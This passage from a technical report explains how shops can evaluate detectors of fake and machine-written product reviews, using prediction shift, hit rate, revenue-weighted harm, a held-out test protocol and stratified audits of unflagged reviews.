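A shop can check whether a detector is partly responding to a review's age by running it on old and new human reviews. If it flags 1% of reviews from 2015 and 9% of reviews that customers wrote under supervision in 2026, it has learned traits specific to 2015 reviews. The new reviews need supervision because those from the shop's own site may contain AI text. Blocking paste, as Soldner and colleagues did, is no longer enough, because participants could retype a review that a chatbot wrote on their phone.

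### When the detector changes the reviews that follow

When a detector wrongly deletes good reviews, the recommender can show the product to fewer people, which leaves the shop with little new evidence that could reveal the mistake. Suppose a recommender shows a new lamp to 1,000 people a week, 2% of them buy it and 5% of the buyers review it. The lamp gets one review a week. If the detector wrongly deletes two good reviews and the recommender then shows the lamp to only 200 people a week, the lamp gets one review every five weeks.

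A shop can't fully measure this effect by running a new detector on old reviews, because the buyers who wrote them saw the old recommendations. It would need to randomly assign products to different treatments and track their later reviews. Randomising by user wouldn't work as well, since users in different groups would still see reviews of the same product.

Leaving suspected fake reviews up for comparison could conflict with a British platform's duty to remove them. It might be easier to defend deleting some flagged reviews and giving others less weight in the recommender, although shoppers would still see the second group unless the platform hid those reviews too.

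### Measuring the recommendations

Shilling research mainly uses two measures of harm. Prediction shift is the change in a promoted product's predicted rating, averaged over users and promoted products:

prediction shift = average of (prediction with the fakes − prediction without them)

The hit rate at *k* is the share of users who have a promoted product among their top *k* recommendations. If 30 of 1,000 users see the lamp in their top ten, its hit rate at 10 is 3%. The hit rate can disagree with the shift in predicted rating. Raising the lamp's predicted rating from 2.0 to 3.0 stars may put it in nobody's top ten, while raising it by 0.05 can move it from eleventh to tenth for many users.

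A shop can test a detector by adding known fakes to a copy of its data, removing the reviews the detector flags, and retraining the recommender on what remains. The shop then compares this recommender's predictions with those of one trained on the original data. Unknown fakes that were already in the data appear in both versions, so their effect mostly cancels out.

The earlier suitcase example shows how much two detectors with equal recall can differ on these measures. In that example, one fake rating raised the prediction from 3.0 to 3.72 when two genuine neighbours had rated the suitcase, but only to 3.04 when 50 had. Suppose a seller posts one fake rating for a suitcase of each kind, and each detector catches a different one. Suppose also that the minimum predicted rating a product needs to enter a user's top ten varies evenly across users from 3.2 to 4.2 stars.

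| Detector | Which fake it misses | Recall | Prediction shift | Hit rate at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The one on the suitcase with 2 genuine ratings | 50% | 0.36 stars | 26% |
| B | The one on the suitcase with 50 genuine ratings | 50% | 0.02 stars | 0% |

Detector A lets the seller reach half of the users with one of the two suitcases, and detector B achieves almost complete protection.

Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, measured the harm from fake reviews by their effect on revenue. Using earlier research on Yelp, they estimated a business's revenue from its average rating and, separately, from its average rating among elite accounts, which Yelp recognises for frequently posting high-quality reviews. They defined the practical effect of an attack as the change in estimated revenue from the fakes that the detector misses.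 This effect was only weakly correlated with recall.

A fraudster can exploit the fact that recall counts every fake equally, however much harm each one does. Suppose staff can check 100 reviews a day, and a fraudster posts 100 obvious fakes from new accounts and 10 careful ones from elite accounts. If the detector ranks the obvious ones highest, the staff remove 100 of the 110 fakes. Precision is 100% and recall is 91%, but the ten fakes from elite accounts, which are the influential ones, stay up.

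Dou and colleagues trained a combination of detectors against a simulated spammer who kept changing the mix of attacks, and weighted each missed fake by its effect on revenue. However, they did not penalize false alarms, because they assumed that staff check each flagged review and never delete a genuine one. A shop that deletes reviews automatically would also have to measure the effect on honest sellers. It can run the detector on data without added fakes and record how much predictions change and, as Ziv and colleagues did, how accurate the recommendations are for ordinary users.

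### A test protocol

A useful test holds out the generator, the prompt, the product category and the time period, both separately and together. The tests of GLD changed the model and the domain only together.

1. Choose a cut-off date, such as 30 June. Use only earlier reviews, accounts and links to train the detector, and set its threshold on human reviews from the last three months before the cut-off. Don't change the threshold afterwards.
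2. Keep each campaign entirely in training or entirely in the test. For the test, use accounts and products that do not appear in the training data, and build the graph for each review only from what existed when it was posted.
3. Hold out at least one whole family of chatbots and one base model, since models from the same family write alike. Have people who haven't seen the training prompts write the test prompts, some of which should include genuine reviews to imitate or ask for mistakes.
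4. Hold out one product category, such as luggage, and collect new human reviews in familiar and held-out categories from verified buyers under supervision.
5. Run the six tests in the table, with the same number of machine-written reviews in each.

| What is new in the test | What can change |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Baseline for the other tests |
| Generator | Recall |
| Prompts | Recall |
| Product category | Recall and false positive rate |
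| Time period | Recall and false positive rate |
| All four | Recall and false positive rate |

Changing only the generator or the prompts doesn't change the human reviews. The last test is needed because the changes can interact. Reviews from a new chatbot may be easy to detect when written with the shop's own prompts but much harder when written with a fraudster's.

With 1,000 machine-written reviews in each test, the margin of error for recall is at most about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 human reviews written under supervision, a false positive rate of 1% has a margin of about 0.6 points. The shop should report recall for each generator and the false positive rate for human reviews separately, because macro-F1 calculated on texts from a single author, human or machine, can be about 50% even for a nearly perfect detector. It can then calculate precision for several possible shares of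 fakes, such as 1%, 5% and 20%.

The shop should also add the generated reviews to a copy of its data and measure prediction shift and hit rate. The fake accounts should follow several posting patterns, unlike FraudSquad's simulated accounts, and some should have a history of purchases.

After launch, the shop needs to regularly check reviews that the detector didn't flag. Random sampling finds few fakes, so the shop can sample more heavily where fakes do the most harm and correct for the uneven sampling in its estimate. In the earlier example, where half of the fakes came from an unseen generator, the detector left 960,500 reviews unflagged. Suppose 100,000 of them are on products with few ratings. Investigators check 500 of these and find 50 fakes, then check 500 of the other 860,500 and find 6. The estimated number of missed fakes is 100,000 × 10% + 860,500 × 1.2%, or about 20,300.

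The margin of error is wide, from roughly 12,000 to 29,000 missed fakes, but even the low end is more than twice the 5,000 the detector would miss if its recall were still 90%. The estimate includes only fakes that the investigators recognise from accounts, devices and purchases, so the true number could be higher. A thousand investigations a month is a lot for a small shop, which could run the check every few months or after a popular new language model comes out.
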